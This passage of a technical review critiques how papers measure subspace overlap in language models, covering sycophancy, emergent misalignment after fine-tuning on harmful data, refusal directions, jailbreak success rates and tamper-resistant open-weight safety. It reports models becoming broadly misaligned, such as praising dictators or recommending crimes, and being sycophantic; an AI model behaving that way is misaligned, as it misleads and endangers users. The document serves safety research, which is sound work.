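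*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* instead argues that optimizers tend to rotate directions rather than change singular values because rotation is the smaller change. For a learning rate of $\eta$, it gives a squared size of order $\eta^2$ for a rotation and of order $\eta$ for a singular-value change. But a singular-value change of order $\eta$ also has a squared size of order $\eta^2$, so the argument fails.

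Restoring only some of the vectors is more informative in principle. For Llama, Jin and colleagues found that restoring the top 768 directions recovered accuracy under the new rule. Near-ties complicate this test because two directions may have swapped places across the cut-off, in which case the mixture of old and new vectors contains one twice and omits the other.

In their most useful experiment, they removed the parts of the gradient that would affect the top singular directions at each training step. Over the last five checkpoints, accuracy under the new rule averaged 8.5%, compared with 5.7% for ordinary training, and accuracy under the old rule averaged 71%, compared with 69% (averages calculated from their results). This suggests protecting these directions helps a little. A control that protected an equal number of random directions would show whether the benefit depends on protecting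 the main ones.

### Comparing gradients by their mean angle

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares individual gradients with each other. A gradient is the change computed from a batch of examples, before the optimizer applies it. For each weight matrix, the study takes the top 128 right singular vectors of each of two gradients and reports the mean principal angle between the subspaces they span. It compares subspaces because single vectors can swap order or flip sign between batches.

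The reference is the standard gradient in a method that reuses each batch of model answers for several updates. As the model drifts from the version that generated the answers, the method discards ("clips") the contribution of tokens whose probability has changed too much. Answers with above-average rewards have a positive "advantage", and the others have a negative one.

| Gradient compared with the standard one | Size relative to the standard one | Mean angle |
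|---|---|---|
| Tokens with probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
| Tokens with probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |
| Answers with negative advantage | 92% | 28.0° |
| Answers with positive advantage | 122% | 40.5° |
| All answers in a single update, without reuse | 98% | 47.4° |

The study calls 47.4° a significant divergence in direction. The mean angle between random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, would be about 81°, so the two gradients are much more alike than random subspaces would be. We would also need the angle between gradients from two halves of the same batch to judge how much of the 47.4° comes from clipping.

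A calculation from the possible lists of angles shows that the mean angle limits the overlap to between 0.40 and 0.54. Very different lists are possible within that range. The two gradients might have about 60 of 128 directions in common and be at right angles in the rest, which would suggest that clipping deletes some directions and leaves others alone. Or all 128 directions might have tilted by 47°, which would suggest a general rotation. The smallest and largest angles would distinguish these cases.

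For the advantage results, another measure may reverse the conclusion. The study infers from the angles that negative answers mostly determine the direction of the update. If the positive part $g_+$ and the negative part $g_-$ add up to the full gradient $g$, their sizes alone determine the ordinary cosines, because

$$\|g_-\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \|g_+\|^2 - 2\langle g, g_+\rangle.$$

From the table's values, the cosine with the full gradient is 0.67 for the positive part and 0.19 for the negative part. A subspace doesn't depend on sign or strength, so a part that largely cancels out can still share the full gradient's subspace. The cosine calculation would not apply if the study normalized each part separately, which the 409% for rare tokens may indicate. Reporting the cosine next to the angle would resolve this.

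### Does supervised fine-tuning rewrite a behaviour's subspace?

Wang and colleagues compare activations, not weights, before and after fine-tuning. They study repetition, in which a model keeps generating the same text, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's stated view. For each model, a classifier selects a few dozen MLP units whose activity predicts the behaviour. The main directions of variation among those units form the behaviour's subspace.

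Wang and colleagues built such subspaces for 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and could increase repetition in every model by amplifying activity in its subspace. They compared training methods only on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained to show more or less of each behaviour using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the subspace, while reward optimization (here, DPO) mostly keeps it and changes how the model uses it.

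The first value in each cell below is for training that encouraged the behaviour, and the second is for training that discouraged it. Retention is how well the original subspace separates examples with and without the behaviour in the new model, divided by how well the new model's own subspace separates them.

| Behaviour and training | Mean squared cosine overlap | Mean angle | Chordal distance | Retention |
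|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, supervised | 0.69, 0.71 | 27.8°, 25.8° | 2.71, 2.58 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 3.6°, 7.2° | 1.00, 1.41 | 1.10, 1.05 |
| Repetition, supervised then DPO | 0.60, 0.60 | 36.1°, 35.2° | 3.04, 2.95 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Sycophancy, supervised | 0.77, 0.80 | 24.7°, 22.0° | 2.56, 2.39 | 0.97, 0.81 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 10.1°, 9.7° | 1.34, 1.33 | 1.00, 0.99 |
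| Sycophancy, supervised then DPO | 0.72, 0.70 | 29.0°, 30.9° | 2.79, 2.92 | 0.88, 0.82 |

#### Other summaries of the same runs

Chordal distance adds almost no information here because it can be calculated from the overlap and the dimension. The mean angle and retention are not equivalent to the overlap, and both also show that DPO preserved more than supervised fine-tuning in all four comparisons. But retention suggests a much smaller change from supervised fine-tuning than the overlap does. Wang and colleagues say that a retention far below 1 would mean the behaviour had moved to a new subspace. The supervised runs scored 0.81 to 0.97, so the old subspace was still useful and "rewriting" is a strong word for the change.

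The largest angle, which the paper does not report, might not distinguish the methods for repetition. Dividing the squared chordal distance by one minus the overlap gives the number of dimensions compared, which is 25 for both DPO runs. In the run that encouraged repetition, the squared sines of the angles add up to 1 and the angles add up to 90°, so at least one direction must have turned by 45° or more. The simplest fit is that 24 directions did not move and one turned by 90°, which would give DPO the maximum largest-angle distance. The other DPO run fits 23 directions that did not move and two that turned by 90°.

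The published values for all six repetition runs suggest that every angle is close to either 0° or 90°. If every angle were exactly 0° or 90°, the mean angle would equal 90° times one minus the overlap, and the published values match this to within half a degree. This would happen if each subspace nearly filled the space of its selected units. The two models would then share one direction for each unit selected in both, and have a right angle for each unit selected in only one. On this reading, an overlap of 0.96 means that 24 of the 25 units the classifier picked before training were picked again afterward. The repetition result would then reflect which units the classifier selects more than any rotation. The sycophancy values do not fit the pattern, so some of their angles must lie between 0° and 90°.

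Wang and colleagues give 26 as the total number of distinct units selected across all the repetition runs, which conflicts with the published overlaps. Two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must share at least 22 dimensions, so their overlap could not fall below 0.92, but the table lists 0.69. The base model alone has 26 selected units, so the 26 probably refers to that model.

#### Truncating to the smaller dimension

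When two subspaces have different dimensions, Wang and colleagues drop the weakest directions of the larger one until the dimensions match. This can hide growth. If training kept all the old directions and added ten weaker ones, the truncated new subspace would be identical to the old one and the overlap would be 1. Truncation can also exaggerate change, because a new subspace that lies inside the old one may lie partly along a direction that was dropped.

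Truncation cannot explain the result here. The dimensions compared range from 22 to 25 for repetition and from 28 to 29 for sycophancy. Dropping one direction lowers the sum of squared cosines by at most 1. If the base model's repetition subspace has 25 dimensions, truncation lowered the overlap for the supervised runs by at most 0.04 and 0.09. Adding these amounts back gives 0.74 and 0.80, still well below the 0.92 and 0.96 for DPO.

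#### How much the behaviour changed

A more serious problem is that DPO hardly changed the behaviour. On the sycophancy preference score, the two supervised runs ended at 0.65 and 0.33, while the two DPO runs ended at 0.47 and 0.44. The share of repeated text was 0.72 and 0.37 after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, it was 0.40 in the run meant to encourage repetition and 0.43 in the run meant to discourage it, the reverse of what was intended. Any training method that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave that behaviour's subspace in place.

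Much of the small change measured in the DPO runs on sycophancy also seems unspecific to what the model learned. After six training steps, the runs training for and against sycophancy had the same overlap with the base model, 0.9498, and the same probability of sycophantic answers. By step 60, the overlaps had fallen only to about 0.94. A fairer test of the two methods would compare DPO with an early supervised checkpoint that had changed the behaviour equally little.

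The order also doesn't carry over to weights in the card-game study, which used a reinforcement learning method other than DPO. Jin and colleagues report that the top eight right singular directions rotated by 0.00° after supervised fine-tuning and by 0.68° after the reinforcement learning that followed.

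## Do different behaviours and trainings share a subspace?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice or insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. One explanation is that narrow training moves the model along directions that many behaviours share, and several groups have looked for those directions by measuring overlap.

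### A persona subspace in one model

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for shared directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. "Persona" here means the character the model writes as. In each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), the model wrote 12 answers under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after instructions describing a reckless, harmful writer and once after instructions describing a cautious, helpful one. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the description of the writer. Taking these differences at 24 layers gives 288 vectors per domain, and Nadaf kept their four strongest directions.

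Nadaf built two controls in the same way, one from contrasts in style (such as formal versus casual) and one from contrasts in topic. The table gives the mean squared cosine overlap between domains, averaged over the six pairs. The chance level is $4/5{,}120 = 0.00078$, and the multiples for style and topic are calculated from it.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of chance | Typical angle |
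|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.801 | 1,026 | 25° |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 45° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 583 | 50° |

An overlap of 657 times chance and an angle of 45° describe the same result, so the large multiple does not mean the subspaces are nearly identical. An angle of 45° is halfway between orthogonal and identical, and if all four angles between two subspaces were 45°, the overlap would be $\cos^2 45° = 0.5$. The multiple is large because random four-dimensional subspaces of such a wide space are almost orthogonal, with angles typically around 88°. It also depends on the width of the model, and the same angles in a space of 1,280 dimensions would give an overlap only 164 times chance.

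As in the comparison of gradients, neither the overlap nor a mean angle shows whether the domains share some directions exactly or all their directions differ by some angle. The published angles are probably means, so distinguishing these cases would require the smallest angle.

Random subspaces are a very weak baseline here, since even the topic contrasts overlap 583 times more than chance. Style overlaps more than persona, so raw overlap is no reason to single out persona as the structure that domains share.

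Nadaf also combined the four persona subspaces into an eight-dimensional shared core, which captured 89% to 94% of each one. The listed chance level of 0.00078 ignores that the core was built from these same subspaces. Even if the four subspaces were mutually orthogonal, the best eight dimensions would capture half of their sixteen directions. The measured overlap is well above half, but the gap is much smaller than the listed chance level suggests.

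### Is persona distinct from style?

Nadaf argues that style scores highest because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. That makes the style subspaces similar across domains but doesn't make persona a kind of style. Nadaf found an overlap of 0.182 between the persona core and an eight-dimensional style core, compared with 0.097 for the topic core and 0.0016 expected by chance. Nadaf concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside style, and that persona is therefore a distinct structure with a stylistic component.

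The comparison between domains tests whether persona looks the same in medicine and finance, while the comparison between cores tests whether persona looks like style. A contrast could pass the domain test perfectly and still capture only style, so the domain test can't replace the core test. Nadaf calls the core test "containment", but when the two cores have equal dimension, it uses the same symmetric formula as the overlap, and one core can lie entirely inside the other only if they are identical.

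Before seeing the results, Nadaf set two thresholds for calling persona distinct. Persona's overlap with style had to be below 0.30, and its overlap with itself across domains had to be more than twice its overlap with style. Persona met both, since its overlap with style was 0.182 and its overlap with itself across domains was 2.8 times as large.

Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a lenient one afterwards, but it doesn't show that 0.30 is the right value. The overlap could be only 0.25 even if the two cores had two of their eight directions in common. The ratio is also hard to interpret because it divides an overlap between four-dimensional subspaces by one between eight-dimensional cores. If the cores' weaker directions are mostly noise, they lower the overlap with style and so raise the ratio.

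The two cores may share one or two directions. An overlap of 0.182 means the eight squared cosines sum to 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. A squared cosine cannot exceed 1, so two are probably appreciable, and if the other six add almost nothing, the larger must be at least about 0.73. The smallest angle between the cores would then be 31° or less, compared with about 86° for random subspaces. Someone who reported the smallest angle would probably conclude that persona and style share a direction.

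If the persona direction close to style is also the strongest one, much more than 18% of the persona contrast is stylistic, because the stable ranks imply that the strongest direction holds 43% to 50% of the energy in each domain's persona contrasts. Projecting the strongest persona direction onto the style core would show whether it is close to style, and would take almost no computing time.

A permutation test gives some further support for a difference. Nadaf pooled the eight domain subspaces for persona and style, relabelled them in other ways and rebuilt the cores. The true labels gave about the lowest overlap of the 70 possible splits ($p = 0.015$). So persona and style are not interchangeable, but the test doesn't measure how different they are. The overlap between the persona core and a second one, built from new prompts and descriptions, would provide a ceiling against which to judge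 the 0.182.

### Removing the persona subspace

The intervention tests are better evidence that the persona directions matter. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations at three layers. Nadaf turned the projection off before testing, so the tests measured what the model had learned without those directions. Another model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

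| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Remove a random subspace of the same dimension | 27.5% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Remove the persona subspace from weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Remove it from activations only after training | 17.7% | 27.9% with no removal |
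| Add the strongest persona direction to the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random direction |

The effect is large and appeared in three training runs, but all the results come from one model with LoRA. The narrow behaviour also disappeared, with the share of answers giving reckless advice in the training domain falling from 90% to 0%. Nadaf notes that this measure uses the same alignment score as the main result, so it would fall whenever answers became better aligned. The projection may have removed either misalignment specifically or the model's ability to write as any bad character. Nadaf had a test that could distinguish these explanations but did not run it on this model.

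The random control is also weak, because a random four-dimensional subspace captures on average only 0.08% of the energy in the activations, so removing it changes very little. The persona subspace, by contrast, was chosen because the activations vary along it. Removing the style subspace would be a fairer control, and would test whether persona and style differ in their effect on behaviour. Nadaf did not try this, but did remove the part of the persona subspace that lies outside the model's "assistant" direction, which is associated with its default character. Misalignment was still 0.0%, even though the persona subspace and the assistant direction had an average cosine of 0.565.

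Removing the same subspace from the weight updates had no effect, so a subspace can matter in activations without the weights having to change along it. The weight experiment trained fewer matrices than the activation experiment, which makes the two results less directly comparable. Nadaf also extracted a subspace from the weight updates of misaligned models but never measured its overlap with the persona subspace, so treating the two as one structure is an interpretation.

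### Do different harmful trainings change the same directions?

If emergent misalignment has a common mechanism, models trained on different harmful data should change in similar ways. Nadaf compared the activation changes in three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. The changes had a cosine similarity of 0.90. The theoretical chance level was 0.014, but random adapters put through the same procedure scored 0.11. Against that more realistic baseline, the similarity is 8 times chance rather than 64 times, which is still strong. Soligo and colleagues had earlier reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between models of this kind.

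However, those three datasets all consist of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added datasets in other formats. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model and averaged the cosines over layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
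| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces a direction more similar to the one from fine-tuning on a preference for unpopular music than to the one from fine-tuning on the same medical advice written as code. The format of the data seems to matter at least as much as its harmful content, so the high cosine similarities among the advice datasets can't establish that all emergent misalignment shares a direction.

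Li and colleagues also removed directions from the medical model. Removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%, so two nearly orthogonal directions can still interact. Removing a random direction would show whether the increase has anything to do with insecure code.

These results are compatible with Nadaf's finding that code shares the persona core. Nadaf's subspaces come from the original model, using descriptions of a writer, while the directions in the table come from models after harmful training. A model may represent recklessness similarly in code and in medicine even if training on insecure code changes the model in some other way. In Nadaf's runs, insecure code produced only 2% to 5% misaligned answers, fewer than the same code presented as teaching material.

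Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. In four models trained on insecure code, misalignment was strongest on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.75. When they told the original models to act evil, the average was −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across models. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it doesn't rule out a shared persona subspace that some prompts activate more than others.

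Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for overlap between the prompts instead. They projected the activations of each test prompt onto the main directions of the training prompts' activations and measured the share of the activations' length that remained. At the last token of the prompt, greater overlap before training went with more similar changes during training. Their measure of how similar the changes were adds the average training change back after the projection, so two sets of changes with the same average could score highly even if they varied along unrelated directions.

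#### Overlap between weight updates

According to Nadaf's summary, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. This supports a common mechanism only if harmless fine-tuning overlaps less. Random subspaces are a poor baseline because LoRA adapters can overlap whatever their tasks are. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, in which $A$ usually starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. If two adapters start from the same $A$ and it changes little, their input subspaces will be similar. Comparing them with adapters from harmless fine-tuning that had the same starting values would control for this.

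*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, with secure code as a harmless control. With LoRA, the insecure-code update projected onto a persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as a random update of the same size. The LoRA update from secure code and the full fine-tuning updates from both datasets were close to the baseline of 1.3 to 1.7 times. The concentration appeared only with LoRA, which is a reason for caution about Nadaf's LoRA results. It was also small, since 3.7 times chance along one of 5,120 dimensions is less than 0.3% of the update's energy, whether the published ratio refers to lengths or squared lengths.

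### Separating refusal categories from the decision to refuse

Behaviours can also overlap because they all end in the same decision. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied five categories of request that models refuse: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive, and against policy. For each request, they took the difference between the last-token activations under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to refuse. Every difference therefore includes the change from complying to refusing, so the categories would overlap even if they had nothing else in common.

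To remove this shared part, they pooled the differences from all categories and found their principal components. They also measured how much more probable the word "REFUSE" was than "COMPLY" in the model's output for each request. They removed the two components that correlated best with this margin, then computed a two-dimensional subspace for each category from what was left. In Llama 3 8B, the average overlap between categories fell from 0.83 to 0.67 (chance is 0.0005), so the shared decision explains some of the overlap but not most of it.

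Sharma and colleagues had to choose how many components to remove, and they repeated the analysis with one to four. The table also gives the correlation between how much two categories' subspaces overlap and the size of the side effect on one category when they removed the other's subspace.

| Components removed | Overlap: Llama | Overlap: Gemma | Overlap: Mistral | Correlation: Llama | Correlation: Gemma | Correlation: Mistral |
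|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The overlap is stable, changing by less than 0.1 in each model. It can rise when more components are removed, because each category's subspace is recomputed and other shared directions can replace the lost ones. The correlation between overlap and side effects is much less stable, and in Llama it falls from 0.54 to almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues chose to remove two components partly because the correlation was strong at that setting, so it is not an independent test of whether overlap predicts side effects.

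A simpler explanation for many of the side effects is that the interventions removed the original category subspaces, which still contained the shared decision direction. Removing any of them could therefore weaken refusal in general. In Llama, removing a category's subspace changed that category's own margin by 4.06 on average and the other categories' margins by 3.71. Removing random subspaces changed the margin by only 0.013, but they are unlikely to contain the decision direction. Repeating the intervention with the subspaces used to measure overlap would be a better test.

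The side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the deceptive category's subspace strongly affected harmful requests, but removing the harmful category's subspace had little effect on deceptive requests. No measure based only on the principal angles between the two subspaces could predict this asymmetry, because those angles are the same in both directions. Sharma and colleagues therefore added the angle between each category's subspace and the decision subspace. Strong side effects occurred mainly when the two categories' subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also close to the decision subspace, although this pattern was weak in Mistral.

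The dimension of the subspace affects the results too. In one layer of Gemma, removing one direction per category changed that category's own margin 1.75 times as much as the other categories' margins. With three directions the ratio was 0.82, so the removal affected the other categories more than its target.

A resampling test might show how much overlap the method can detect, but it is unclear what the test compares. The average overlaps, reported at a single layer, are 0.69 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemma and 0.33 for Mistral. If these compare a category with itself across samples, then in Mistral two different categories overlap about as much as two estimates of the same category. If they compare different categories, they show that the average overlap is stable, but not that each subspace is stable.

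### When the subspace is a single direction

When two subspaces are both lines, there is only one angle between them, so there is no need to choose a summary. Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal directions this way. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which uses preference pairs as DPO does. They then computed each model's refusal direction from 256 prompt pairs and compared the directions layer by layer.

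In all three model families, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions, and training on reasoning gave the most different one. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72. The other summaries follow from these two numbers:

| Cosine | Angle | Mean squared cosine overlap | Chordal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.64 | 0.60 |
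| 0.72 | 44° | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The ranking is the same in every column, although a cosine of 0.72 looks like stronger agreement than an overlap of 0.52. Nadaf's overlap for persona between domains is also almost exactly 0.52, but this is a coincidence. The cosine is the only one of these measures that has a sign.

In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar refusal directions but differed the most in safety. Jailbreaks from one test set succeeded 44% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 39% after training on reasoning, and 3% after ORPO. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction, and this distance grew unusually large in the later layers after ORPO. ORPO also used a different set of prompts from the other two methods, so some of the differences could come from the data.

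The cosine between whole weight updates is a one-dimensional measure too. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) used it to compare LoRA updates from several methods of training Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics. The updates from supervised fine-tuning and two close variants stayed similar in every layer, while DPO's update diverged from them most in the deeper layers. Comparing only the early layers would therefore make supervised fine-tuning and DPO look more alike than they are.

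## Which measure fits which claim?

A measure fits a claim if some value of that measure would show the claim to be false. The mean squared cosine overlap does not fit the claim that two subspaces share nothing, because it can be close to zero even when they share a single direction. The smallest principal angle would be exactly zero in that case, which would show the claim to be false.

| Claim | Quantity that could refute it | Reason |
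|---|---|---|
| A and B share nothing | Smallest angle, against its chance level | One shared direction is enough to refute the claim |
| A and B are the same subspace | Largest angle, for equal dimensions, against a repeat run | One direction that differs is enough to refute the claim |
| A lies inside B | A one-sided measure, from A to B | B may have directions that A lacks, but not the reverse |
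| A and B share much on average | Mean squared cosine overlap, against a matched control | Every direction counts, and the control shows what any two trainings share |
| Removing A will not harm B | Energy of B's updates or activations inside A, then an intervention test | The damage depends on how much B uses the directions in A |
| One training undoes the other | Cosine between the two updates | A subspace has no sign |
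| A and B separate the same prompts in the same way | Centered kernel alignment (explained below) | The angles contain no information about prompts |

Some disputes over published results come from testing a claim in one row of the table with a measure from another. Whether safety has its own subspace of the weights is largely a question about removal, but part of the evidence is average overlap. "Persona is distinct from style" could mean that the two share nothing or share little on average, and Nadaf's threshold tests only the second.

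Two subspaces will rarely pass a test of whether they are the same, because the weakest directions kept are mostly noise. A more realistic claim, which the overlap can test, is that the subspaces from two different trainings are as similar as those from two runs of the same training.

### Containment and the worst case

The containment gap takes each direction in $\mathcal{A}$, finds its distance from $\mathcal{B}$, and reports the worst:

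$$\gamma(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{B}) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A},\ \|a\|=1}\ \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \|a-b\|.$$

If the dimension of $\mathcal{A}$ is no larger than that of $\mathcal{B}$, the gap from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{B}$ is the sine of the largest principal angle, as Ye and Lim explain. If it is larger, some direction in $\mathcal{A}$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal{B}$, so the gap is 1. For example, the gap from a line to a plane containing it is 0, but the gap from the plane to the line is 1. Mandolesi (2022), in *Asymmetric Metrics on the Full Grassmannian of Subspaces of Different Dimensions*, complains that most authors neglect this asymmetry and use a symmetrized version, which is always 1 when the dimensions differ.

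The gap also obeys a one-way triangle inequality. If the gap from a safety subspace to a second subspace is 0.1, and the gap from the second to a third is 0.1, then the gap from the safety subspace to the third is at most 0.2, so the third also nearly contains the safety subspace.

Its weakness is that one stray direction determines the result. A less sensitive one-sided measure is the average share of $\mathcal{A}$ that lies inside $\mathcal{B}$, which is the sum of the squared cosines divided by the dimension of $\mathcal{A}$. Mandolesi prefers an angle whose cosine is the product of all the cosines, but this angle saturates as quickly as the Binet–Cauchy distance.

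Sometimes the worst direction is exactly what matters. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study how to make a released model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Their method enlarges some singular values of the weight matrices. This makes the loss so sharply curved that training has to take tiny steps or else diverges. To guarantee the effect, they need a lower limit on the curvature, which depends on products of matrices. Enlarging $B$ does little to the product $AB$ if $A$ ignores the directions that $B$ writes to. They prove that for $r \ge k$,

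$$\sigma_k(AB) \ \ge\ \cos\theta \;\sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_k(B),$$

where $\theta$ is the largest principal angle between the top $k$ output directions of $B$ and the top $r$ input directions of $A$.

The mean cosine would not give a valid bound. Suppose $B$ writes to the first and third axes and $A$ reads only the first and second, all with strength 1. The angles are 0° and 90°, so the mean cosine is 0.5, but the second singular value of $AB$ is 0.

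A guarantee based on the largest angle is safe but pessimistic. In a two-dimensional test by Rosati and colleagues, the guaranteed value after a 72° rotation was 0.86, while the true value was 2.56. After a 90° rotation, the guaranteed value was 0 and the true value was 2.53. The largest angle is also easy to misread. In discussing the bound, they write that $\cos\theta = 1$ means perfect alignment in at least one direction, but that describes the smallest angle. When the largest angle is zero, all $k$ directions are aligned.

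### Classification errors depend on the noise

The best summary can change with the amount of noise in the data, even when the question stays the same. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* considers two classes of data, each lying near its own $k$-dimensional subspace, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. If the subspaces share $r$ directions and the noise is very small, the probability of confusing the classes is at most about

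$$c\,\sigma^{\,k-r} \prod_{i=r+1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sin\theta_i},$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly each class varies.

A rough argument explains the form. A point in one subspace is easy to mistake for a member of the other only if it lies within about $\sigma$ of the other subspace. If the point has coordinate $x$ along a direction with angle $\theta_i$, that direction contributes $|x|\sin\theta_i$ to the distance. The chance that this contribution is below $\sigma$ is roughly proportional to $\sigma/\sin\theta_i$. All the unshared directions must meet this condition, so the chances multiply. Shared directions contribute no distance, so they drop out of the product.

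When the noise is large, the bound depends on the angles only through $\sum\cos^2\theta_i$, and so only through the chordal distance. The paper compares two pairs of planes, one with angles of 0° and 90° and the other with two angles of 45°. Both pairs have a chordal distance of 1. With heavy noise, their error rates were almost the same. With little noise, errors fell faster for the second pair as $\sigma$ decreased. This matches the theory, in which a tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ lowers the bound tenfold for the first pair and a hundredfold for the second.

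To find out whether a monitor could tell two kinds of activation apart, a researcher should check for shared directions if the activations lie close to their subspaces, and measure average overlap if they don't. The theorem assumes that both kinds of activation have an average of zero, so it does not cover the refusal direction, which is a difference between averages.

### Weighting directions by their use

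Principal angles treat all the directions in a subspace alike, including those the model hardly uses. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) weights them by the data. Let $H$ hold a model's activations on many prompts, one row per prompt, after subtracting the average. Projecting onto two subspaces with bases $A$ and $B$ gives $X = HA$ and $Y = HB$, and

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} = \frac{\|A^\top C B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top C A\|_F\,\|B^\top C B\|_F}, \qquad C = H^\top H.$$

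CKA equals the mean squared cosine overlap if the subspaces have equal dimension and the activations vary equally in every direction, which makes $C$ a multiple of the identity. In real models, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the two measures can differ. For two lines, CKA is the squared correlation between the activations' coordinates along them. Lines at right angles have an overlap of 0, but if those coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, their CKA is 0.64.

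Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report both measures. They trained two linear classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. For questions with four options, each classifier's weights span a subspace of at most three dimensions.

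| Measure | Middle layers | Late layers | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean angle | 60° to 80° | nearly 90° | 88.7° |
| CKA | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | up to about 0.2 |

In the late layers, the mean angle indicates that the two subspaces are unrelated, but CKA indicates that they still carry related information. Park, Pyun and Jo attribute the difference to the uneven variation of activations, though the labels probably contribute as well. The models chose the correct option 33% to 59% of the time on the three benchmarks used for this comparison, so the two classifiers often had the same target and their outputs should be correlated regardless of their directions.

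An angle near its chance level can still be informative. Across eight benchmarks, the mean angle was larger where the model's answers disagreed more often with the first classifier. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen correlation was not statistically significant.

CKA cannot test whether two models use the same directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that CKA does not change under rotation or uniform scaling. If fine-tuning rotated all of a layer's activations together, the CKA between the old and new activations would be 1, but a refusal direction taken from the old model might no longer work in the new one.

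### Testing measures against known structure

Theory leaves open which measure works best on real weights. One way to find out is to test which measure recovers known structure. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira did this for the attention heads of GPT2-small in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Earlier work had identified heads that together complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Yamagiwa and colleagues used that work to label 36 of the model's 144 heads.

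Each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the model's 768 dimensions and reads from three others through its query, key and value matrices. For every pair of an earlier and a later head, the test compared the subspace the earlier head writes to with those the later head reads from. It then ranked the pairs by similarity and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads have labels.

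| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| CKA, applied to the weights | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Simplified Composition Score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

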